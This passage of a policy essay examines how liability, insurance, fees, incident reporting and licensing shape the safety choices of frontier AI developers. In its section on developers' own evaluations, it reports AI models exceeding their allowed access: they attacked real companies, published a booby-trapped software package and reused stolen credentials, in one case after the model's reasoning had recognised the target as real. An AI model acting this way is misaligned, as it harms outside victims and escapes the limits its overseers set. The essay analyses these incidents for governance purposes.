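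In 2007, the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's award is mostly for risks to such people. He argues that a statute would give developers fair warning of what they might have to pay, which might satisfy the Court. But fair warning addresses objections about surprise better than it addresses the 2007 ruling.

Weil was due to give a talk in February on a plan that combined punitive damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance (Harvard College, 2026). Insurers charge for risk every year, so the insurance part does not depend on a smaller accident or a lawsuit.

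### How nuclear plants are insured

The Price-Anderson Act has required the American nuclear industry to carry insurance since 1957. The Act caps liability and makes it strict in effect, because an operator must give up most of its defences after a serious accident. Liability is also exclusive, meaning that the operator's cover pays even if a supplier was at fault, so insurers do not have to insure dozens of companies against the same accident.

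American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the first layer of cover, about $500 million per site. If that runs out, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any harm beyond that.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this scheme a successful precedent for AI. The pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations. Another insurer, which the operators own jointly, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

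It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every plant. No accident has yet cost enough to draw on the second layer.

### Copying the scheme for AI

Trout proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability well above what they could pay on their own. He argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make companies less active without making them more careful.

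The safeguard example suggests otherwise. If the developer had $200 billion of insurance at a premium that exactly matched the risk, the safeguard would save it $200 million a year, just enough to cover the safeguard's cost. A $500 billion cap would raise the saving to $500 million, so the higher cap would matter for any safeguard that cost between $200 million and $500 million.

Insurers could not provide that much cover. In his December 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout estimates that a company can obtain at most $20 billion of cover, even with several large policies. US property and casualty insurers have combined reserve capital of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $500 billion claim would use up almost half of it.

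A second layer like the nuclear industry's would have to supply the remaining $180 billion. The nuclear scheme spreads its second layer over more than 90 reactors, but there are only a few frontier developers. If there were five, each would have to promise $36 billion, more than the hypothetical developer's yearly sales.

The next table shows the effect of compulsory insurance if the law did not cap liability. It assumes that premiums match the risk and that the insurer pays in addition to the developer's own $100 billion.

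| Compulsory cover | Yearly saving on the premium | Total saving from the safeguard | Worth its $200m cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100m | No |
| $20bn | $20m | $120m | No |
| $100bn | $100m | $200m | Break-even |
| $400bn | $400m | $500m | Yes |

The largest insurance cover on the market would therefore add only $20 million to the incentive. But an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that leaves the safeguard out. If the law required insurance and only one insurer offered it, the developer would have to install the safeguard or stop operating. With several competing insurers, the developer could look for one that did not require the safeguard.

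### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, and requiring all customers to pay part of each loss. Trout (2025) examines when these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

He finds that insurers have the most potential to improve safety where accidents are rare, very large and harm people who are not the company's customers. The company then has no regular losses to learn from and does not stand to lose customers over an accident. Success depends on the insurer. One that covers a whole industry can pay for safety research without competitors sharing the benefit, and it does not have to cut its prices to win customers. Some insurers have failed by underpricing risks to gain market share, and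 others by encouraging customers to fill in forms rather than become safer.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow law that requires insurance only for catastrophes and encourages developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. A captive would leave the risk with the developer and bring in no outside judgment.

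Oil and gas drilling provides some of the best evidence that compulsory cover can work. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that environmental outcomes improved sharply after Texas required producers to have financial cover for the damage they might cause. Some small companies with poor records left the industry and others produced less, but the largest producers hardly changed.

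Frontier developers are more like those large producers. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. He expects insurers to help them with other problems, such as underfunded safety research, the race for market share and the industry's shared reputation. Insurers could also correct overconfidence. The developers that move fastest probably underestimate the danger most, and a premium would make them pay now for a risk they would otherwise dismiss. This works only if the insurer judges the risk better than they do, and the insurer would have no past AI catastrophes on which to base its estimate.

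### What insurers cover now

Most insurance policies were not written with AI in mind. Trout describes three kinds that a developer may already have:

- A policy for technology errors may pay when an AI agent gives a client wrong information or puts a bug in its code.
- A general liability policy may pay when a product that contains the AI injures someone or damages physical property.
- A cyber policy may occasionally pay when an agent creates a security weakness or makes a data breach worse.

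Brokers expect these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements and copyright claims. Few mention AI explicitly, so an insurer could dispute a claim, although courts tend to favour the customer when the wording is unclear. The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward case because nothing physical was damaged and no client had bought faulty work. OpenAI would probably have the best chance of recovering such a loss under a cyber policy.

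Insurance cover for AI is becoming narrower. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Ordinary policies also almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions and the limits on each claim leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

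Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that stricter liability could also dramatically raise what potential victims pay for their own insurance. If the increase exceeded the value of the extra safety, strict liability would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

### Charging the developer a fee, or its rivals the bill

A government could insure risks that private insurers will not cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the state a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. The fee for the $400 billion that the hypothetical developer could not pay would be $800 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it. The $400 million annual saving would restore all of the incentive lost because the developer could not pay for the full harm, even if no accident ever happened.

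The fee would work much like a tax on risk, and the difficulty is setting it. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. This discourages them from repeating the popular view, but it does not ensure that they are right. If they did not recognise the safeguard's value, the fee would not fall when the developer installed it.

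Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, which would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. The proposal is based partly on the American associations through which insurers cover a failed competitor's debts.

In the example, four rivals with $100 billion each could cover the missing $400 billion. The developer would still lose only its own $100 billion, so its incentive would not change. But the safeguard would save each rival an average of $100 million a year, so together they would have good reason to demand it or even pay for it. They would need to know what was happening inside a competitor's laboratory and have some power to intervene. The nuclear industry has such a system in its institute, but frontier developers do not, and they guard their research closely.

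### Making directors pay

A company's owners can lose only what they have invested, but the law could also take money from the people who run it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might make directors and senior executives personally liable for a catastrophe if the company never hired competent independent experts to investigate its risks, or if it left out a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that could plausibly have prevented the harm.

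Nobody could pay for $500 billion of harm out of their savings. Personal liability can still change a decision because the executive decides whether to use a safeguard, while the shareholders pay for it. Suppose a rival already uses the safeguard, and an executive has $50 million outside the company and owns 0.01 per cent of its shares. Without the safeguard, the executive has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of losing the $50 million, an average loss of $100,000 a year. The safeguard costs shareholders $100 million a year, after subtracting the damages it saves them. The executive's share of that cost is $10,000, so the executive would be better off installing the safeguard.

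A founder with 5 per cent of the shares would bear $5 million, so the same threat would not be enough. It would also not be enough for an executive who expected a $1 million bonus for releasing the model early. If most of a founder's wealth is in the company's shares, a catastrophe would wipe it out anyway, so personal liability would add little.

Companies also commonly buy insurance for their directors and promise to cover any damages the directors owe. The insurance could still pay after the company had failed, so a legislature would have to restrict it for the threat of personal liability to have its full effect. The threat of prison, which Senator Murphy says his bill could bring, does not depend on how much money an executive has.

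### Racing harder when ruin is near

Liability can make a company in serious trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the court's judgment. The developer might take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If the gamble fails, the owners are no worse off, because they were already going to lose everything.

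Suppose the invented developer, with its $100 billion in assets, expects to owe $150 billion. It could rush out a new model that has a 20 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and an 80 per cent chance of losing $60 billion. The release would lose $28 billion on average, so a solvent company would not attempt it. But this company's owners will be left with nothing unless the release succeeds, in which case they keep $50 billion, so the gamble is worth $10 billion to them on average. If the company failed, they would lose nothing more, however much the rushed model had harmed strangers.

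Ramakrishnan worries that developers in this position would race even faster to build more capable systems. He thinks negligence law reduces the danger somewhat, because a developer that might still win its case has more to lose, and new recklessness could turn the jury against it. The prospect of a government rescue might not reassure its executives, who could lose their money, status and influence even if the company survived.

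A developer could also reach this point without an accident. Anthropic's purchases and leases for the year to September 2027 will cost slightly more than a year's sales at its recent rate. Its high valuation should help it raise money, but a company with such large commitments could quickly get into financial trouble if its sales and share price fell together.

### Can a fine avoid the problem?

A fine based on turnover avoids the problem of uncollectable damages because a regulator can impose it before any catastrophe, while the company can still pay. The maximum EU fine for the invented developer is $900 million, less than 1 per cent of its assets. If the developer had a 44 per cent chance of being fined that amount, the expected fine would replace the missing $400 million incentive.

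But turnover is a poor guide to how much harm a company could do. In the EU, a new laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million. Fines also deter a company less when it is close to ruin. The owners of the developer that owed $150 billion would still go ahead with the rushed release if they expected an additional $900 million fine for it. If the gamble failed, the company could not pay the fine, and if it succeeded, the owners would keep $49.1 billion instead of $50 billion. To prevent the release, a regulator would have to order the company to keep the model off the market.

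## What each system leads developers to investigate and disclose

Fines, damages claims and orders to withdraw a model all depend on somebody knowing that something has gone wrong, and with frontier models that person usually works for the developer. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and found three.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and by the next day staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet.

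In each test, Anthropic had instructed the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left an internet connection open.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real.
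- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, including a security company's scanner. The model then used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

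Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, they might never have known they had a claim. But the review came about three months after the first intrusion. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over.

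Anthropic probably had no duty under California's frontier AI law to report any of this. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the grounds for a report as injuries, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. Anthropic's account describes none of these. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that even the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". Ordinary data-breach laws would not have helped much either, because they mainly require the organisation holding the data to notify people, and these organisations did not know about the breach.

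The position in Europe is less clear. The AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents involving their most capable released models, and the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, so an incident involving a few hundred rows of data may not qualify. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August, three days after Anthropic's announcement.

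California's present law mostly requires developers to report what they have already found, not to search for more. OpenAI has since asked the state to close part of this gap by making developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### How a finding becomes evidence

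Anthropic's post lists precautions that could have prevented the intrusions, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs live. A victim's lawyer could use that list to argue that the company was careless.

Ramakrishnan thinks liability can discourage developers from looking for faults, which seriously limits what lawsuits can do. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look, because a bad result may frighten customers. Liability adds to their reluctance because a record of the fault can help a claimant prove that the model caused the injury. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. He sees no comparable regime for AI, although society depends on the developers' own staff to discover what their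 models might do.

Suppose a test costs $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause $300 million of harm. Fixing the fault costs $50 million and works two times out of three. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes loses $30 million on average if it doesn't test. If it does test, it pays $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of paying another $50 million for the repair and an average of $100 million for the harm that remains. Its average loss is then $25 million, so it runs the test. But if a jury would double the damages because the company had known about the fault, testing would raise the average loss to $35 million, and the company would do better not to test.

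The first half of this example is also the best reply to Ramakrishnan. A company that pays for every accident wants to know about faults so that it can prevent some accidents. The reply fails when the finding increases the damages by more than the repair reduces them, or when victims would be unlikely to trace the harm to the company without the finding.

Switching from negligence to strict liability would only partly help. Claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, so a company would have less to fear from documents showing it. But Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad behaviour would still lead juries to award more for pain and suffering, and could bring punitive damages. Evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the company, because claimants would need to prove little more than that its model caused the harm.

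He gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model. If customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer has logs that could link it to a cyberattack. If anyone can download the model, misuse is more likely but harder to trace. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of damage. With the server release, the chance of an attack is 5 per cent, and victims could trace it to the developer 80 per cent of the time. With the download, those figures are 10 per cent and 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $4 million for the server release and $2 million for the download, so it saves money by choosing the release with twice the expected harm. Under negligence, a court might find the server release careful and the download careless, and the developer would then expect to pay nothing for the server release and $2 million for the download.

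### Can lawsuits force the information out?

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Claimants in negligence cases have a strong reason to use this power because they need to show what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawyers had helped start car recalls in this way. The suit by Adam Raine's parents alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before a rival. The allegation has put OpenAI's testing schedule before a court and the public.

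Lawyers can't obtain results from tests that nobody ran, though. Claimants also need experts to explain the documents. Former employees of the big developers founded and largely staff many of the independent testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many of them still own shares in their old companies. These organisations also rely on the developers' goodwill for access to new models, so their staff may be reluctant to testify against the developers.

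Failing to test can itself be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. A court could likewise hold a developer responsible for omitting a cheap and obvious test that its rivals also omit. The claimant would still have to link the missing test to the injury, but Ramakrishnan says courts are often lenient about causation once carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, the judges let a finding of causation stand because the careless act had increased the risk of the type of accident that occurred. This approach works for tests that experts already know about, but nobody can easily blame a company for omitting a test that no one had thought of, and some of the worst dangers may be ones that no one has thought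 to test for.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They rely on nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records could reduce an operator's exposure. Their paper also describes "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The two findings are compatible because records help a company that expects them to show it was careful, while a company that suspects a serious fault has more reason to avoid creating any.

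### Reporting to a regulator that can fine you

A developer that reports an incident to the authority that can fine it may be supplying evidence against itself. The EU's AI Act does not guarantee a lower fine in return. For example, a developer with a 20 per cent chance of being caught and a possible fine of $900 million has an expected loss of $180 million if it doesn't report. If reporting made the full fine certain, it would lose $900 million by reporting.

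The Act makes hiding an incident riskier, because a company that does so commits a second breach if it gives the Commission a misleading answer or none at all. But this added risk arises only if the Commission asks the right question. A developer that never looked for incidents can truthfully reply that it knows of none, although it may have broken its separate duty to test the model.

Employees can tell the Commission what to ask a developer. Help Net Security describes an online inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a developer in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, but they must identify themselves. The AI Office's general complaints form does not cover the duties of model developers.

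California protects staff from retaliation if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may therefore not be protected. Anonymous reporting also has limits, because a company can often guess who sent a report if only five people saw the test result.

Anthropic's account suggests that no employee knew about its intrusions before July. If so, neither channel would have uncovered them before then. Whistleblowers can stop a company from hiding problems its employees know about, but they can't force it to look for new ones.

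### When the applicant chooses the tests

Licensing gives developers a better reason to investigate, because they need evidence to get a licence. They may still choose tests that they expect the model to pass, or repeat a test until it does. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a particular test by luck, a developer that runs five independent versions of the test has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to put in its application.

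Drug regulation shows how much a licensing authority can learn by seeing every result. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration against what medical journals published about them. The agency judged about half of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of those in the journals appeared positive. Companies had told the agency about the trials in advance, so they could not hide the failures from it. An AI licensing authority could also require applicants to register their tests beforehand and submit all the results.

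It could also use its own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic acknowledges. A government tester still needs access to the model, but its income does not depend on the developer.

### Making it cheaper to confess

A regulator can encourage developers to report breaches by discounting the fine. The developer with an expected fine of $180 million would gain by reporting if the fine for a reported breach were below that amount, which requires a discount of just over 80 per cent on the full fine. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a discount of this size barely weakens deterrence, because the company expects to pay about as much as before. The regulator also saves the cost of finding the breach. If whistleblowers raised the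 chance of being caught to 50 per cent, a discount of just over 50 per cent would be enough.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a breach through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. It can still recover any money they saved by breaking the rule. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that companies that reported themselves and committed to further checks went on to comply better. Conscientious companies may be more likely to report themselves, so the reduced fine may not explain all of the improvement.

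A discount does less for breaches the company doesn't know about. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures instead increase the damages when a developer has injured someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. They could also increase the damages for a developer that never hired competent, independent investigators. Suppose a developer's agent has done $10 million of damage that the victim has a one in five chance of discovering. Under ordinary rules, the developer pays $10 million if it discloses the damage and an average of $2 million if it doesn't. The damages for a concealed injury would have to exceed $50 million to make disclosure cheaper.

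Ramakrishnan doubts that larger awards would be enough, especially for harms that would bankrupt the developer anyway. He concludes that the law must both require developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check that they do.

### How American aviation gets reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

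The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details and sends out alerts about hazards. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation another way, it still finds the pilot at fault but waives the penalty, provided the violation was not deliberate, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years.

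People in aviation have sent NASA more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes these have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Denmark is a clearer test of whether protecting people from punishment leads them to report more. After a 2001 law shielded Danish air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year, according to Naviair, which employs them. Controllers were presumably not making sixty times as many mistakes, so most incidents had gone unreported before the law.

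California has adopted part of the aviation model. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state will keep incident reports confidential and publish an anonymised summary of them each year. But the law doesn't waive penalties for developers who report, and a yearly summary is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. Anonymity is also harder to preserve among a handful of developers than among thousands of pilots, because a rival could often guess whose model a report described.

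Even so, the developers would benefit from a faster way to warn each other. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. Anthropic did not search its own tests until late July, after OpenAI's public admission. Anthropic could have started searching almost two months earlier if it had received a protected report in May, although its first intrusion had already happened by then.

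## Licensing and approval before release

A licensing authority can block the release of a dangerous model by withholding permission. Licensing laws already bar American drug and aircraft makers from selling a new product until an agency has examined the test results and agreed that the product is safe enough.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that his company favoured licensing with risk assessments before deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites his testimony and sets out one of the most detailed designs for approving AI before release, modelled on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft.

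### From application to revocation

The design assigns licensing to a hypothetical agency in the Department of Energy. A developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. It needs permission to start training if the total exceeds 10^26 operations, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. The agency could also require permission for a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

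The application for permission to train has five parts:

- the model's design, training data and planned uses;
- a training timetable, with the computing power for each stage;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with margins of error;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- the security of every data centre and office that will hold the model.

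A board of agency officials and independent experts decides on the application. The decision comes this early because a model can be stolen, and a spy who copies its weights has the whole model even if the developer never meant to sell it.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and tests it. If the results fall outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can also pause training, for example if the model already matches the best existing ones a third of the way through. Developers therefore have a reason to forecast honestly, because they pay for protection they do not need if they guess too high and risk a pause if they guess too low.

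While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must achieve and which tests will show that it does. The requirements should be as specific as possible. One FAA rule requires a plane's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Aircraft with unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

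The developer then runs the tests, using methods that draw out the model's worst behaviour. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the tests and can add its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can either change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release to which that requirement does not apply.

If the agency approves a model, it gives the developer a document that lists the permitted uses and conditions. Any other use is illegal. After release, the agency keeps testing the model, collects incident reports and inspects the company. It can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval.

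### Permission to train, to use or to release

A law could adopt part of the design by requiring permission at just one of three points. The choice of point determines which accidents the authority can prevent.

| Permission to | What the authority examines | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Plans, forecasts and security | Theft, and accidents in training or early tests | Abilities that nobody forecast |
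| Use inside the company | The finished model and the company's controls | Accidents during the developer's own work | Accidents before the finished model reaches the authority |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards for customers | Misuse by customers and accidents in their hands | Everything the developer does before release |

*Certified Safe* accepts that a first law might cover only release, and that a requirement to get permission for training could be added later, once models become more attractive to thieves. A release licence is the easiest of the three to enforce because the authority can see what is on sale, but it leaves developers free to run a dangerous model in their own laboratories.

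### What a refusal costs

Suppose the invented developer releases one new model a year and earns $10 million a day in profit from it. A 20-day delay would cost the developer $200 million, as much as the safeguard costs for a year. A refusal is harsher than a fine equal to the lost profit, because the developer still has to install the safeguard before it can sell the model.

If the authority could always tell whether the safeguard worked, the developer would gain nothing by leaving it out. But a real test will pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. The next table assumes that a refusal delays the release by 30 days, which costs $300 million. A careful developer needs that time to convince the authority that its safeguard works, and a careless one needs it to install the safeguard.

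| Quality of the test | Refusals with the safeguard | Refusals without it | Average cost of installing it | Average cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | $200m | $500m |
| Good | 10% | 60% | $230m | $300m |
| Weak | 10% | 30% | $230m | $150m |
| Useless | 30% | 30% | $290m | $150m |

The developer installs the safeguard under the first two tests but not under the others. If the authority wrongly refuses one in ten careful applicants, it must notice a missing safeguard at least 46 per cent of the time for the developer to install it. The maximum EU fine needed only a 22 per cent chance of punishment. However, a licensing authority examines every model submitted to it, while a regulator that relies on fines must first find the breach, and past EU fines have been far below the maximum.

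Waiting time that every applicant faces adds nothing to the incentive to adopt the safeguard, because a 60-day review would cost this developer $600 million either way. A review could also cost society more than it saves. The safeguard is worth $300 million a year to society after its own cost, so delaying each yearly release by more than 30 days would cost the developer more than society gains from the safeguard. The actual loss to society is smaller if customers buy from a rival in the meantime, and larger if the model would have been very useful to them. A review might also catch other faults, but on these figures an authority needs to be quick as well as accurate.

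Refusing approval has one clear advantage over damages and fines: its effect does not depend on the developer's wealth. It works just as well against a new laboratory with no sales or a company close to bankruptcy as against a wealthy developer.

### Licensing a model or supervising a company

Computing power is a convenient way to decide which models need a licence, because the developer knows the figure before training starts, but it becomes a worse guide to danger every year. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that a model at the 10^26 threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, could be matched in ability for $1 million by 2028. An authority that kept the threshold would miss dangerous models that used less computing power, but if it lowered the threshold, it would have to examine far more models, many of them harmless.

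*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes choosing which companies to regulate by a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, and then regulating how the company works. Financial regulators treat large banks and insurers in a similar way. The rules could cover security, internal use and testing for all of a company's models, regardless of how much computing power went into each.

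This fits how developers work better than a licence for each finished model. A frontier laboratory constantly changes its models, runs many versions at once and uses some of them to do research. Supervisors who know the company can notice when staff ignore alarms or a team tests agents without monitoring, and neither fault would appear in an application about a single model. The approach would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, so a law would probably need some way to cover it too.

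Supervision is weaker than licensing when a model is about to be released, because a supervisor who has doubts must order the company to stop, whereas a licensing law keeps the model off the market until the authority agrees. A government could combine the two by licensing the company itself, as it does with banks. But suspending that licence would be drastic, since the hypothetical developer has total sales of about $82 million a day and its customers would lose every model at once. The developer would know that an authority might refuse one new model fairly readily but hardly ever close the company.

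Either approach needs requirements, which can be broad, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, or specific, such as a set test with a pass mark. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording without improving safety. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with mostly broad principles under close oversight and making them more specific over time. They reason that nobody yet understands the risks well, and that regulators can judge a company's safety work more easily than they can write detailed rules for it.

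Their advice suits supervision better than licensing. A supervisor can discuss a vague duty with a company for months, but an applicant with a finished model wants to know what it must show to be approved. If the requirements are unclear, even a careful developer may be refused, and the table above shows that wrongful refusals weaken the reason to be careful. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation assumes developers can cope with uncertainty, and that more rules might be better if they cannot.

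### Proposals in Congress

Several American bills come close to licensing, but most of them stop short of making a developer wait for a yes.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licences in a 2023 framework, which tied them to risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, is milder. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy, though not to pass, before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that ignored the programme would owe at least $1 million a day, and that minimum is only a tenth of the invented developer's daily profit from its new model.

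The bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a safety board and require access to a new model 45 days before its release, with daily penalties for companies that didn't comply. Opponents blocked it in September 2026. The 45 days would cost the hypothetical developer $450 million if they began only after it had finished its own tests, but might cost it nothing if they ran alongside those tests.

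Also in September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a government power to block releases. The government could stop the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a focus that might leave out models whose main danger is hacking.

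A power to block is weaker than a licence because it lets a product be released if the government does nothing. American drug law has used both systems. In 1937, more than 100 people died after a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked only the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell. Congress responded the next year with a law that let a company sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. Congress did not require the agency's approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad. Under the Senate plan, as under the 1938 law, an official who was short of staff or unsure of the evidence would let the product through.

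Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to a law that year but described a dispute in the talks over how far it should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. Her own framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. Such reports would help a licensing authority, but a reporting requirement does not make developers wait for permission before release.

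Since the November elections, the ideas have become more ambitious, though President Trump could still veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several that the next Congress may take up:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
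- Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.
- Representative Ted Lieu would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a process for testing and verifying models, led by the federal standards agency.

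The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, an ability OpenAI's agents have already shown. The definition has other parts, so this ability alone might not bring today's models under the bill's ban. The FRONTIER Act also includes an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

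### How China approves chatbots

China already has a prior-approval system. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. This is legally a filing, but in practice a company waits for the internet regulator to accept it before offering the service to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

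The tests have clear pass marks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second limit is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also questioned the models directly. One company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and took months to pass.

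Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models, so prior approval does not have to halt an industry. But the system mostly tests what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and a company can prepare for that with filters and lists of forbidden words. It is much harder to write 2,000 questions that show whether an agent will break out of a test environment. The measures also exempt companies and research institutions that do not offer their service to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could run an unreleased hacking model in its laboratory without filing anything.

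### Can the tests be trusted?

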